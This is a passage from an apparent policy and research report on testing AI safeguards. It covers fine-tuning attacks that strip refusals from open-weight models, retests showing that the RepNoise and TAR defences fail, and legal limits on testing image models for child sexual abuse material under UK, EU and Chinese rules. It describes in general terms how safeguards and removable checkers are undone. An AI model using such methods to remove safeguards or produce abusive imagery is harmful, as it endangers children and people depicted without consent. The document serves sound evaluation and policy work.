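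Attackers also need to remove a model's safeguards only once. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a pilot study of terrorist misuse, modified open-weight models of this kind had almost no guardrails left. A developer should therefore judge a safeguard by how hard it would be to remove for the most capable person willing to share the result.

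### Why a test can prove weakness but not strength

The effort that a tester reports is the smallest amount that worked among the attacks tried. In symbols,

*E*(reported) = min over attacks tried ≥ min over all possible attacks.

If a tester undoes a safeguard in 100 steps, the safeguard is at least that weak. A better tester may find an attack that needs less effort, but the original attack will still work. But even if a tester fails after 10,000 steps, someone else may succeed in 50.

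Hossain and colleagues showed that test results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. This lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3 8B after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under their full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences in that comparison. A developer could therefore mislead buyers by reporting only the weak test, even if the reported result was accurate.

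Even a well-funded test can underestimate what attackers could do with a model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and they had OpenAI's own training methods. They still warn that they may have underestimated what others could get out of gpt-oss, because their specialist datasets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

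Tamper tests can also reveal weaknesses in closed models that prompt tests miss. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks in 64 of 65 model versions. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat them in 60 of the 65 versions. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak might achieve. However, all 65 versions came from a single small model.

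### Durability claims that failed a second test

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) described TAR as the first method to prove robust in the paper's tests. These covered 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning, and the paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Rosati and others had made a similar claim for RepNoise. Their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

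Qi, Wei and colleagues retested both methods, using the developers' published models. For RepNoise they also kept the original code, data and training settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them differently in each of five runs. At two of the three training settings, the most harmful result was almost the same as for the model without RepNoise. The original paper's results were reproducible, but they came from a single fixed order. TAR also failed in some runs when the researchers repeated the original attacks with different random seeds.

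Testers should repeat each attack and report the worst result. An average over runs would hide that result, which matters because an attacker can repeat a failed run.

Other small changes made the defences look weaker, including a different implementation of the same training procedure and slightly different wording of the test questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend claiming only what a well-defined test has shown. They did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible, and they acknowledge that these methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

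Later tests found that TAR's resistance came with a large drop in general-knowledge scores. Hossain and colleagues found that a published TAR version of Llama 3 8B had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the ordinary chat version. But it scored about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the chat version, although 8 points of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format.

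### Testing with harmless data

Customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it for harmless purposes. Harmless fine-tuning therefore needs a separate test, which is more relevant to most business users than a test of malicious fine-tuning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that standard evaluations often miss this damage, so a company may deploy a weakened model without knowing.

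The tester fine-tunes the model on several kinds of ordinary data and gives it the same refusal test before and after. This test also needs repeated runs, because results in Cao and colleagues' experiments varied widely with the random seed.

A safeguard can pass a test of harmless fine-tuning but fail one of malicious tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, on Llama 3 8B. After harmless fine-tuning, the average harmfulness score was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious tampering, it was 0.85 with or without CRL. CRL could therefore be worth including in a model sold to businesses, but it would not justify publishing a dangerous model. A single "tamper resistance" score would hide the difference between the two test results.

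### What a new model adds to existing ones

Releasing a model whose safeguards can all be undone may still do little harm if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing models, search engines and other tools. A developer estimates it by removing the new model's safeguards and comparing the model with the best alternatives available to the same people.

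Wallace and colleagues compared their altered gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models and OpenAI's closed o3. They also tested a commercial research tool, apparently based on an open model, to estimate what such a model could do with web search. On outside biology tests, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, which contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The researchers did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage.

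The alternatives a release is compared with can also make it look safer than it is. A closed model may be more capable, but its filters and account bans limit what an attacker can get from it. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what jailbreaks could extract, which is a generous assumption about how much help people already had. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in October 2026. A developer that releases weights matching today's best closed model would give attackers those capabilities that much earlier, without the filters.

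Small marginal increases in risk can also add up. If a developer may release any model that adds less than 5 points to the best open model's score, six successive releases that add 4 points each will all pass, yet together they will raise the score by 24. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

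### Recommended practice and who should pay

The framework, published in November 2026, treats worst-case tests under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. It calls for auditors with full access to the weights, comparisons with existing models, and new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods or tools. It sorts models into three zones. Green models can be released with standard precautions, yellow ones need a restricted or staged release, and red ones stay unreleased while their developers reassess them. Because nobody can recall weights once they are released, the framework sets a stricter limit on dangerous capability for open models than for hosted ones.

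The framework cites Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. The company first let selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through an API, and finally published the weights. This gives defenders time to prepare, but it does not remove the model's ability to develop attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases and at about $1,000 each.

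In a review last updated in August 2026, Casper and colleagues are more cautious about what testing can deliver now. Researchers still have no standard procedure, and they measure effort in tokens, steps, computing or working time. Casper and colleagues call for tests that cover the full range of possible changes and for research into which attacks are redundant, since running every attack is impractical.

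Few developers do much of this testing. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they propose, and most met none. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public evidence that leading developers thoroughly tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Its experiments suggest that such testing matters more for larger models, whose dangerous capabilities grew substantially when the safeguards were removed.

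Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter that open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Outside researchers showed that the claims for RepNoise and TAR were overstated, which they could do because the developers had published the models. But testing after release can improve only the next model. The developer should therefore pay for the worst-case test before release, when it alone can still decide not to publish. It should not be the only tester, since it gains from a favourable result.

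Testing need not cost every developer the same. Hossain and colleagues' software is free, and a small developer can run it on a small model with far less than OpenAI's budget. Under the framework, the most intensive testing and outside audits would be reserved for models that exceed the best closed ones, and models well below that level would face much lighter requirements. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests that researchers publish how informative and how burdensome each test is, so that a regulator can choose the less burdensome of two equally informative tests. For harmless fine-tuning, the developer can try typical datasets, but only the business customer has its own data, so the customer is best placed to repeat the refusal test before putting its version into use.

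## Testing for images that are illegal to make

A tester measures a safeguard by trying to defeat it and counting how often it fails. If the safeguard is meant to block child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the tester may commit a crime each time it fails. UK law prohibits making or possessing an indecent photograph of a child, including an AI-generated image that looks like a photograph. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) concludes that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce such images. The same applies to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

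Some companies test anyway. Black Forest Labs hired Cinder to test FLUX.2 with prompts meant to produce CSAM. But the legal risk is greatest when a safeguard fails, which is the result a developer most needs to know about. The developer then can't check whether a repair has worked by repeating the prompts that got past the safeguard without taking that risk again.

The law makes some safeguards harder to test than others. A filter on requests checks only text, so a developer can disconnect the image generator and count how many prohibited prompts the filter blocks. Testing a filter on finished pictures requires prohibited pictures, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Safeguards built into the weights, which matter most for open-weight models, are the hardest to test lawfully, because the only direct way to find out whether a model can make prohibited pictures is to have it try.

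### Lawful substitutes

A tester can check separately whether a model draws children and whether it draws adult nudity. If it can't draw nudity, it is unlikely to combine the two. If it can draw both, the test doesn't show whether it will combine them. Many models will be able to draw both, since most customers want a model that can draw children, and some nudity remained in Friedrich and colleagues' experiments even after strict filtering. A user may also be able to supply a missing concept by uploading a photograph or fine-tuning the model.

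Creţu and colleagues' harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses, tests whether a model can combine concepts. But someone would also have to run the illegal test to find out how well the substitute predicts the prohibited case.

Another option is to check the training data against a list of known illegal images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, keeps a list of digital fingerprints of over 3 million such images. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) recommends that developers use this list to block known images from their training data. Auditors can run this check without creating new illegal images or looking at existing ones.

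However, the list contains only images that someone has already found and verified. Suppose a training collection has 1,000 illegal images, of which 600 are on the list. If the developer removes those 600, a second audit using the same list will find nothing, although 400 remain. A model trained on a clean collection can also still combine lawful concepts into an illegal image. Outsiders can rarely carry out an audit, because most developers keep their training data private. Thiel could do so only because LAION had published its index.

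Testers can also use content that a developer may prohibit but that is lawful to generate, such as violence or adult pornography. This shows whether the developer's filtering and training work in general, but the results may not carry over to CSAM. A developer might permit adult nudity but train hard against any sexual image of a child, so its model would do badly on the lawful test and well on a test for CSAM. Another model might refuse every obvious request for nudity and still respond to indirect requests involving children. Passing any number of lawful prompts therefore sets no upper limit on a model's failure rate for CSAM.

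### The British defence for testers

In November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a proposal to let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run the direct test. Parliament included this power in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Section 111 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences, but it does not itself protect any tester. Authorised people may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which would suit a laboratory examining a model that offenders have traded. They may also test whether a technology can be used to create such material, which the developer of a general-purpose image generator needs to know.

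Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating fake intimate images of adults. The November amendment replaced a narrower power in an earlier version of the bill, which was limited to investigating image generators for child sexual abuse.

The Act lets ministers set most of the conditions through regulations. The regulations can allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and to charge fees to recover the scheme's cost. They can also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The UK government argues that the conditions are likely to be technical and that ministers may need to authorise new testers quickly. It also promised a group of experts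 to help design safeguards against leaks of illegal images and to protect researchers' wellbeing.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026. By early December there was no public sign of regulations under it or of an authorised tester. Until ministers make the regulations, nobody can use the defence, so testers face the same legal risk as before.

The defence would also leave testers dependent on developers in some cases. The IWF could download an open-weight model and test it, but section 111 gives it no right to test a closed model with the filters switched off. The section also does not require testers to publish their results or developers to act on them.

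Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said the change would ensure that child safety is "designed into AI systems, not bolted on as an afterthought". Section 111 does not distinguish between built-in and added safeguards. It refers only to "technology", which could mean the model's weights alone or a product with all its filters. An authorised tester would learn most by testing both, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards.

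For an open-weight model, a thorough test would also include fine-tuning on prohibited images. This would mean making a model that produces CSAM, which is an offence under another part of the Act. Section 112 lists that offence, so the regulations could permit such a test. Ministers may still be reluctant to authorise one, because a leaked model could produce any number of illegal images.

### Offences for makers of abusive models

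The offence of making such a model is separate from the testing scheme. Under section 72 of the Act, it will be a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a program or service for creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess or supply one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create equivalent offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. None of the three sections had come into force by August 2026.

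The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says the offence targets people who optimise ordinary models for abuse, for instance by training them on abuse images or pictures of a particular child. The IWF found one webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A general-purpose model with weak safeguards would probably fall outside it, because the offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model for, not on everything it can generate.

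Another new offence comes closer to requiring safeguards. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the Act has made it a crime to make or supply a tool for generating fake intimate images. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent anyone from using the tool to make such images without the subject's consent. Those steps could be in the weights or in filters. But the offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the maker or supplier intended the tool for this use, so it may not cover an ordinary image generator.

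### Testers in the United States

A British authorisation would not protect staff who run the same test in California. US federal law prohibits producing or possessing child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. Federal law had no exception for safety testing in 2025, when Britain announced its scheme.

Under Section 2252A of the federal criminal code, someone charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This could help a researcher who came across an illegal image by accident, but not one who was testing how many a model would produce.

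The law on wholly artificial images is less settled in the United States than in Britain. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involve no real child and are not legally obscene, and Congress passed a narrower law in 2003. Testers can't safely rely on this distinction, because they can't know in advance whether a model's output will be obscene or resemble a real child. A company that runs the direct test therefore depends on prosecutors choosing not to charge it.

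### What the British figures count

On the day the government announced its scheme, the Internet Watch Foundation published figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM had risen from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025 (*AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules*, 2025).

Each report is a webpage with at least one confirmed illegal image or video, and many have more. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) called the 426 reports "pieces" of material, which makes them sound like single images. The number of images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, but the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

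More recent figures show a clearer increase. The IWF found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

These counts depend partly on where and how hard the charity's analysts looked. The counts are good evidence of a growing problem, but they do not show which models produced the images or whether testing before release would have prevented them. If offenders mostly use open-weight models that they have fine-tuned themselves, a test can help only if the developer changes or withholds the model after a bad result.

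### Permission or duty

Child-protection groups welcomed the defence but want testing to be compulsory. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC told the BBC that "this cannot be optional". The IWF wants the law to require a test before release to ensure that an AI system "cannot be adapted to generate CSAM". Taken literally, that requirement would probably prevent the release of every open-weight image model that can draw people, because a tester cannot prove that no amount of fine-tuning would make the model produce CSAM. A duty to run a specified test and report the result would be much easier to meet.

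Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have required providers of online services, including generative models, to assess how likely people were to use them to create such images. It is number 209 in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers. Providers covered by the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, the regulator that enforces it. In the debate in Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Kidron described the government's defence for testers as "permission, not obligation" and said her amendment would also require companies to reduce the risk within 14 days.

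One supporter added that a legal duty would help parents who sued a company for damages. Another peer agreed with the aim but pointed out that companies would be assessing themselves. The amendment did not make clear what standard an assessment had to meet or what would happen if it was superficial. The objection is serious because a company could comply by writing a report without running a difficult test. It applies less to a duty that specifies the test and requires an independent organisation to run it.

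The government opposed the amendment. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, had argued earlier that it would overburden Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and create legal uncertainty by duplicating the Online Safety Act. In March 2026, the government asked Kidron to withdraw it in favour of a government amendment that would bring more AI services under that act. Kidron replied that officials had told her the government's version covered only chatbots. Section 72, as passed, does not include the duty she proposed. A minister has since told MPs, in a debate published by Westminster Brief, that the government now has powers to regulate chatbots that were previously outside the rules.

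The government also opposes compulsory testing of the most advanced AI models in general. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, warning that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. This argument is weaker for CSAM than for other risks, because several large developers have already pledged to act against it and a narrow test is unlikely to drive them out of the British market. The argument is stronger for small foreign developers of open-weight models, who could ignore a British duty while people in Britain kept downloading their models.

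## The European Union's ban on systems that lack adequate safeguards

The European Union has made adequate safeguards a condition of putting certain AI systems on the market. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban extends to general image generators and chatbots that lack adequate safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the Act, as points (ba) and (bb).

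### From nudify apps to general chatbots

The European Commission's original proposal for the regulation, a package meant to simplify the AI Act, did not include the ban or any other change to the list of prohibited practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments proposed the additions. An obvious target was "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes.

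In early 2026, people used Grok, the general-purpose chatbot inside the social network X, to make countless sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, thinks this probably caused a bigger public outcry than any of the small nudify services had. A ban on apps made for undressing people would have missed Grok, so the final text matters most for general-purpose products like it.

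### What the ban covers

Point (ba) concerns realistic pictures, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Only the depiction of the person has to be realistic, so a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, but a cartoon would not. The point does not cover nudes of people who cannot be identified, or edits to an existing intimate picture that expose nothing more, such as a change of brightness.

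Point (bb) covers CSAM as defined in a 2011 EU directive, including wholly artificial images, regardless of consent. It makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, for example for the police. According to Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the regulation, such a defence can cover tests of whether a system complies with the ban. But a developer in a country whose law has no such defence faces much the same problem as a developer in Britain.

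The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for businesses and public bodies that use an AI system, but only if they use it to make prohibited material. An advertising agency may still make ordinary pictures with an image generator that lacks adequate safeguards. People acting privately are not deployers under the Act, so someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbour is subject to criminal law instead.

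### When missing safeguards break the ban

A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate prohibited content, regardless of any filters. A company may still offer a service for intimate images made with consent, but under Recital 12 it should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

For any other system, an authority must show that prohibited content is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that someone can get without significant technical modification. It must also show that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent that outcome and to correct misuse. A provider can therefore comply by making a system that does not produce such content, or by putting reasonable and adequate safeguards on one that otherwise would.

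Foreseeability depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user features. A model that was trained on explicit pictures and lets users edit uploaded photographs plainly meets this condition. After Grok, the provider of any capable photo editor would struggle to deny foreseeability. A developer that removed nudity from the training data has a better case, though its model may still produce some.

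"Reproducible" is harder to define, because the regulation does not specify a failure rate. Friedrich and colleagues found that the same prompt often produces an unsafe picture on some attempts and not on others. An authority would therefore find few reproducible failures if it required the same result on every attempt, but many if it asked only whether a persistent user would succeed. The second standard seems better, since a person who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only one picture.

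How much of the blame stays with the original provider depends on what counts as a "significant" technical modification. Rewording a prompt modifies nothing, and retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures is surely significant. It is less clear whether small changes with large effects count. Deleting a checker takes a small edit to the code but leaves the system unguarded, and loading a small file of extra weights trained by somebody else may take a minute but can change the model's output completely. The provider remains responsible after either change if "significant" refers to effort, but not if it refers to effect. Effort makes more sense as the measure, because every successful removal of a safeguard has a large effect, so the other reading would excuse providers even when their safeguards were trivial to remove.

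The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" prohibited content, while Recital 12 sets the lower standard of sufficiently reducing its likelihood. The difference matters because no tested safeguard is perfect. In OpenAI's own tests, 0.52% of prompts for prohibited sexual images got past one version of its image product. At that rate, a user who made 200 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. A provider could reasonably argue that 0.52% is a sufficient reduction, and an authority could as reasonably reply that the product does not reliably prevent a determined user from producing such images. A court could use the recital to help interpret the article, but the recital cannot override it.

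The provider must also be able to correct misuse that it observes or that others report after launch, including new ways around the safeguards. A system that passed every test at launch could still violate the ban later if its provider ignored a workaround that users were sharing.

### Which safeguards count

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards, and two of them, data cleaning and refusal training, are built into the model. Most of the others are outside the model's weights, including filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, abuse detection and a procedure for handling reports. The list is open-ended, and the regulation does not rank built-in safeguards above added ones, so in principle a provider could rely on filters alone.

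The safeguards a provider chooses must be reasonable for the system. Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited content. A company therefore can't defend a filter that fails by pointing out that its competitors use the same one, or assume that a safeguard that is adequate this year will be adequate next year. An authority that took FLUX.2 as the state of the art might conclude that other popular open-weight image models, which did much worse in Black Forest Labs' tests, lack adequate safeguards.

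The word "demonstrably" implies that a provider should have test results to show. But neither the new points of Article 5 nor the recitals specify a test, a number of attempts, an acceptable failure rate or an independent tester. A provider doesn't need approval before launch, so an authority will often see the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the draft describes how the bans work and complements existing guidelines on the Act's other prohibited practices. Those existing guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. If the new guidelines have the same status, a provider that follows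 them will have a good argument in a dispute but no immunity. For now, the only binding standard is the article itself, which does not specify whether safeguards must be built into a model or added to it.

### A hosted generator with a permissive model

Suppose a company hosts an image generator whose model would readily edit a photo of someone to make them appear nude, but adds strong filters to prevent this. The ban applies to AI systems, so the filters count as part of the product. Because the model's capabilities make prohibited images foreseeable, the company's only defence is that the filters are adequate.

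That defence can succeed. OpenAI and Google block prompts for nude pictures of real people, and Koever cites such blocks as an example of the safeguards the law refers to, but notes that users can get around them. Getting around a block doesn't by itself prove a breach, because the company can retrain a filter, close accounts and respond to complaints. But the company must keep its filters running. A lapse like the one that switched off Anthropic's weapons classifiers for some contractors would leave an image model with no protection unless the company had also suppressed nudity in its weights.

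### An open-weight model with a removable checker

A developer that publishes only a file of weights could argue with some force that the ban doesn't apply to it, because the AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and a recital to the original Act explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The argument is weaker for a release like Stable Diffusion's, which came with code for turning prompts into pictures and a checker for the results. Lawmakers evidently expected the ban to reach at least some open releases, since the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not extend to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, and Recital 12 mentions open-source releases when it discusses corrective measures.

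If it does, a removable checker is a poor defence. Users will foreseeably leave it out, which takes almost no technical work, and under Recital 12 the assessment of whether safeguards are adequate includes foreseeable circumvention of this kind. The developer then has to show that the model does not readily produce prohibited images without its checker, which means relying on filtered training data or suppressed concepts. So although the regulation doesn't require safeguards to be built in, it pushes developers of open-weight models towards built-in safeguards, because those are the only ones an ordinary user can't switch off.

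Correcting misuse is harder for these developers, since the old weights keep working on private machines. The recital calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. A developer could publish a safer version and perhaps ask download sites to remove modified copies.

### A third party's fine-tuned version

If someone fine-tunes that open model on explicit pictures and publishes the result as a tool for undressing people, they break the ban whatever safeguards the tool has, because prohibited content is its intended purpose. Koever reads the new rules to mean that a deliberately modified open model, such as one with its safeguards removed, counts as a new development, and that whoever modified it is liable for it. The regulation does not state this explicitly, but the reading fits both the Act's definition of a provider and the condition about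 significant modification.

A company that weakens a model's safeguards by accident is in a more awkward position. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can partly bring back an erased concept. If a small company fine-tuned a model on fashion photographs and nudity came back in this way, the company would be offering a system with weakened safeguards, perhaps without knowing it, and would probably need safeguards of its own. The original developer could say that someone else's training caused the change. But if ordinary fine-tuning regularly had this effect, an authority could reply that the developer should have foreseen it, and that a few minutes of training on harmless pictures is hardly a significant modification. No court has yet decided which fine-tuning counts as a significant modification.

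### Fines and the first days of enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), while small and medium-sized businesses face the lower. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe up to €700 million, while a nudify service with €2 million in turnover could owe at most €140,000. The fine is a serious threat to the provider of a popular chatbot, but a small operator might treat it as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the product would matter more to that operator, if an authority could enforce it.

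National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI. The office is generally responsible when the same company or group makes both the general-purpose model and the product built on it. The Commission also supervises AI systems embedded in very large online platforms, so it would handle a new case like Grok's. National authorities such as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur would handle most small nudify services. Koever reports that the Bundesnetzagentur has received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI work. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

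Two days after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable, according to *Perversapps* (Peters, 2026). On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta whether nudify apps were available through their services and what they had done to stop them. That law may be a more practical way to act against operators who ignore the AI Act, since many users find the apps through app stores and search engines.

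### Too vague, too weak or too strict

An obvious complaint about the ban is that a provider cannot tell in advance whether its safeguards are good enough. The terms "reasonable", "adequate", "significant" and "reliably" are open to dispute, and the largest fines under the Act depend on them. One reply is that a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and might let a company comply by installing a filter that didn't work. The lawmakers argue in Recital 14 that requiring only reasonable and adequate measures keeps the ban proportionate. These replies justify a flexible standard, but they don't explain why the law could not at least describe the evidence a provider should keep.

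Critics of the ban's treatment of open-weight models disagree with one another. Before the text was final, the German organisation AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Koever, it argued that this would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the large companies that already dominate it. The condition about significant modification largely answers that concern.

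In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the ban to cover both the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, whose pages place a link to a nudify tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images of them online at the time. Another 22 appeared on gateway pages.

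The ban on systems does not clearly apply to a page that only links to one. It already applies to anyone who offers a modified open model for prohibited purposes, so the larger problem with such tools is finding and reaching the people responsible. Shultz and colleagues themselves note that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. Stricter duties on the original developers would help only if better built-in safeguards made later modification much harder, and so far attackers have undone most such safeguards cheaply.

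Criminal law may soon fill part of the gap for CSAM. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in June to update the 2011 directive, with rules on AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce such material. The agreement still needs formal adoption, and member states must then write it into their own laws.

### Duties on the most capable models

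The 2024 AI Act separately regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It places the strictest duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Providers must evaluate these models (including with adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights from theft.

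| | Ban on intimate images and CSAM | Duties on models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Systems of any size | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Main requirement | No prohibited purpose, and adequate safeguards | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| Prescribed testing | None | Model evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Enforced by | National authorities and the AI Office | The Commission alone |
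| Highest fine for a large company | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Enforceable since | 2 December 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The ban specifies a result and leaves the testing to the provider, whereas the duties on models require testing but let the company decide much of what risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, sets out those duties in more detail. Its safety chapter concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, rather than nudify apps. A company can cite an adequate code to show that it meets its duties, but signing one creates no legal presumption of compliance (Recital 41).

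Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these providers, evaluate their models, order them to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. This lets it ask how a safeguard performs inside the model as well as in the finished product. A company that offers a leading model through its own chatbot may have to satisfy both sets of rules. The duties on systemic risk do not apply to an image generator trained with much less computing, even if its developer has a small testing budget and many people use it. The ban is then the main provision in the Act that requires the generator to have working safeguards against sexual abuse.

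## Rules on release in China and the United States

Unlike the European ban, China's rules set numerical thresholds that generative AI services must meet. These first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that keeps the main thresholds, took effect on 1 November 2025. The United States has no such test and no general legal requirement for federal approval of new models, but the government restricted access to two leading models in 2026.

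### Filing with the Chinese authorities

China enforces its tests mainly through a procedure called filing. Rules from 2023 require companies to file with the authorities any public generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2024 document, providers were to assess themselves against its requirements, either in-house or through an outside firm, and submit the report when they filed. An in-house report needed the signatures of the people in charge of the company, its safety assessment and its legal affairs.

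A provider could replace a required measure with a different one if it explained how the substitute achieved the same effect and supplied proof.

The 2025 standard, GB/T 45654-2025, also lists filing among the tasks it supports. It is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number indicates. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given how intensely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they release new models.

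### Sampling the training data

Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or a published dataset, providers take a random sample, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They sample again after collection, with the same limit, and then filter all the data with keywords, classifiers, human checks or other methods.

An assessor then checks the remaining data. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software examines at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

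These limits are loose. A collection of a billion pictures could include 20 million unacceptable ones and still pass the software check. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a curve for an image generator, which implies that 2% unsafe images would have nearly two thirds of the maximum effect. Their categories differ from China's, so the comparison is rough, but a developer that only just passed might get little more than a third of the benefit of removing every image its classifier could find.

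### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

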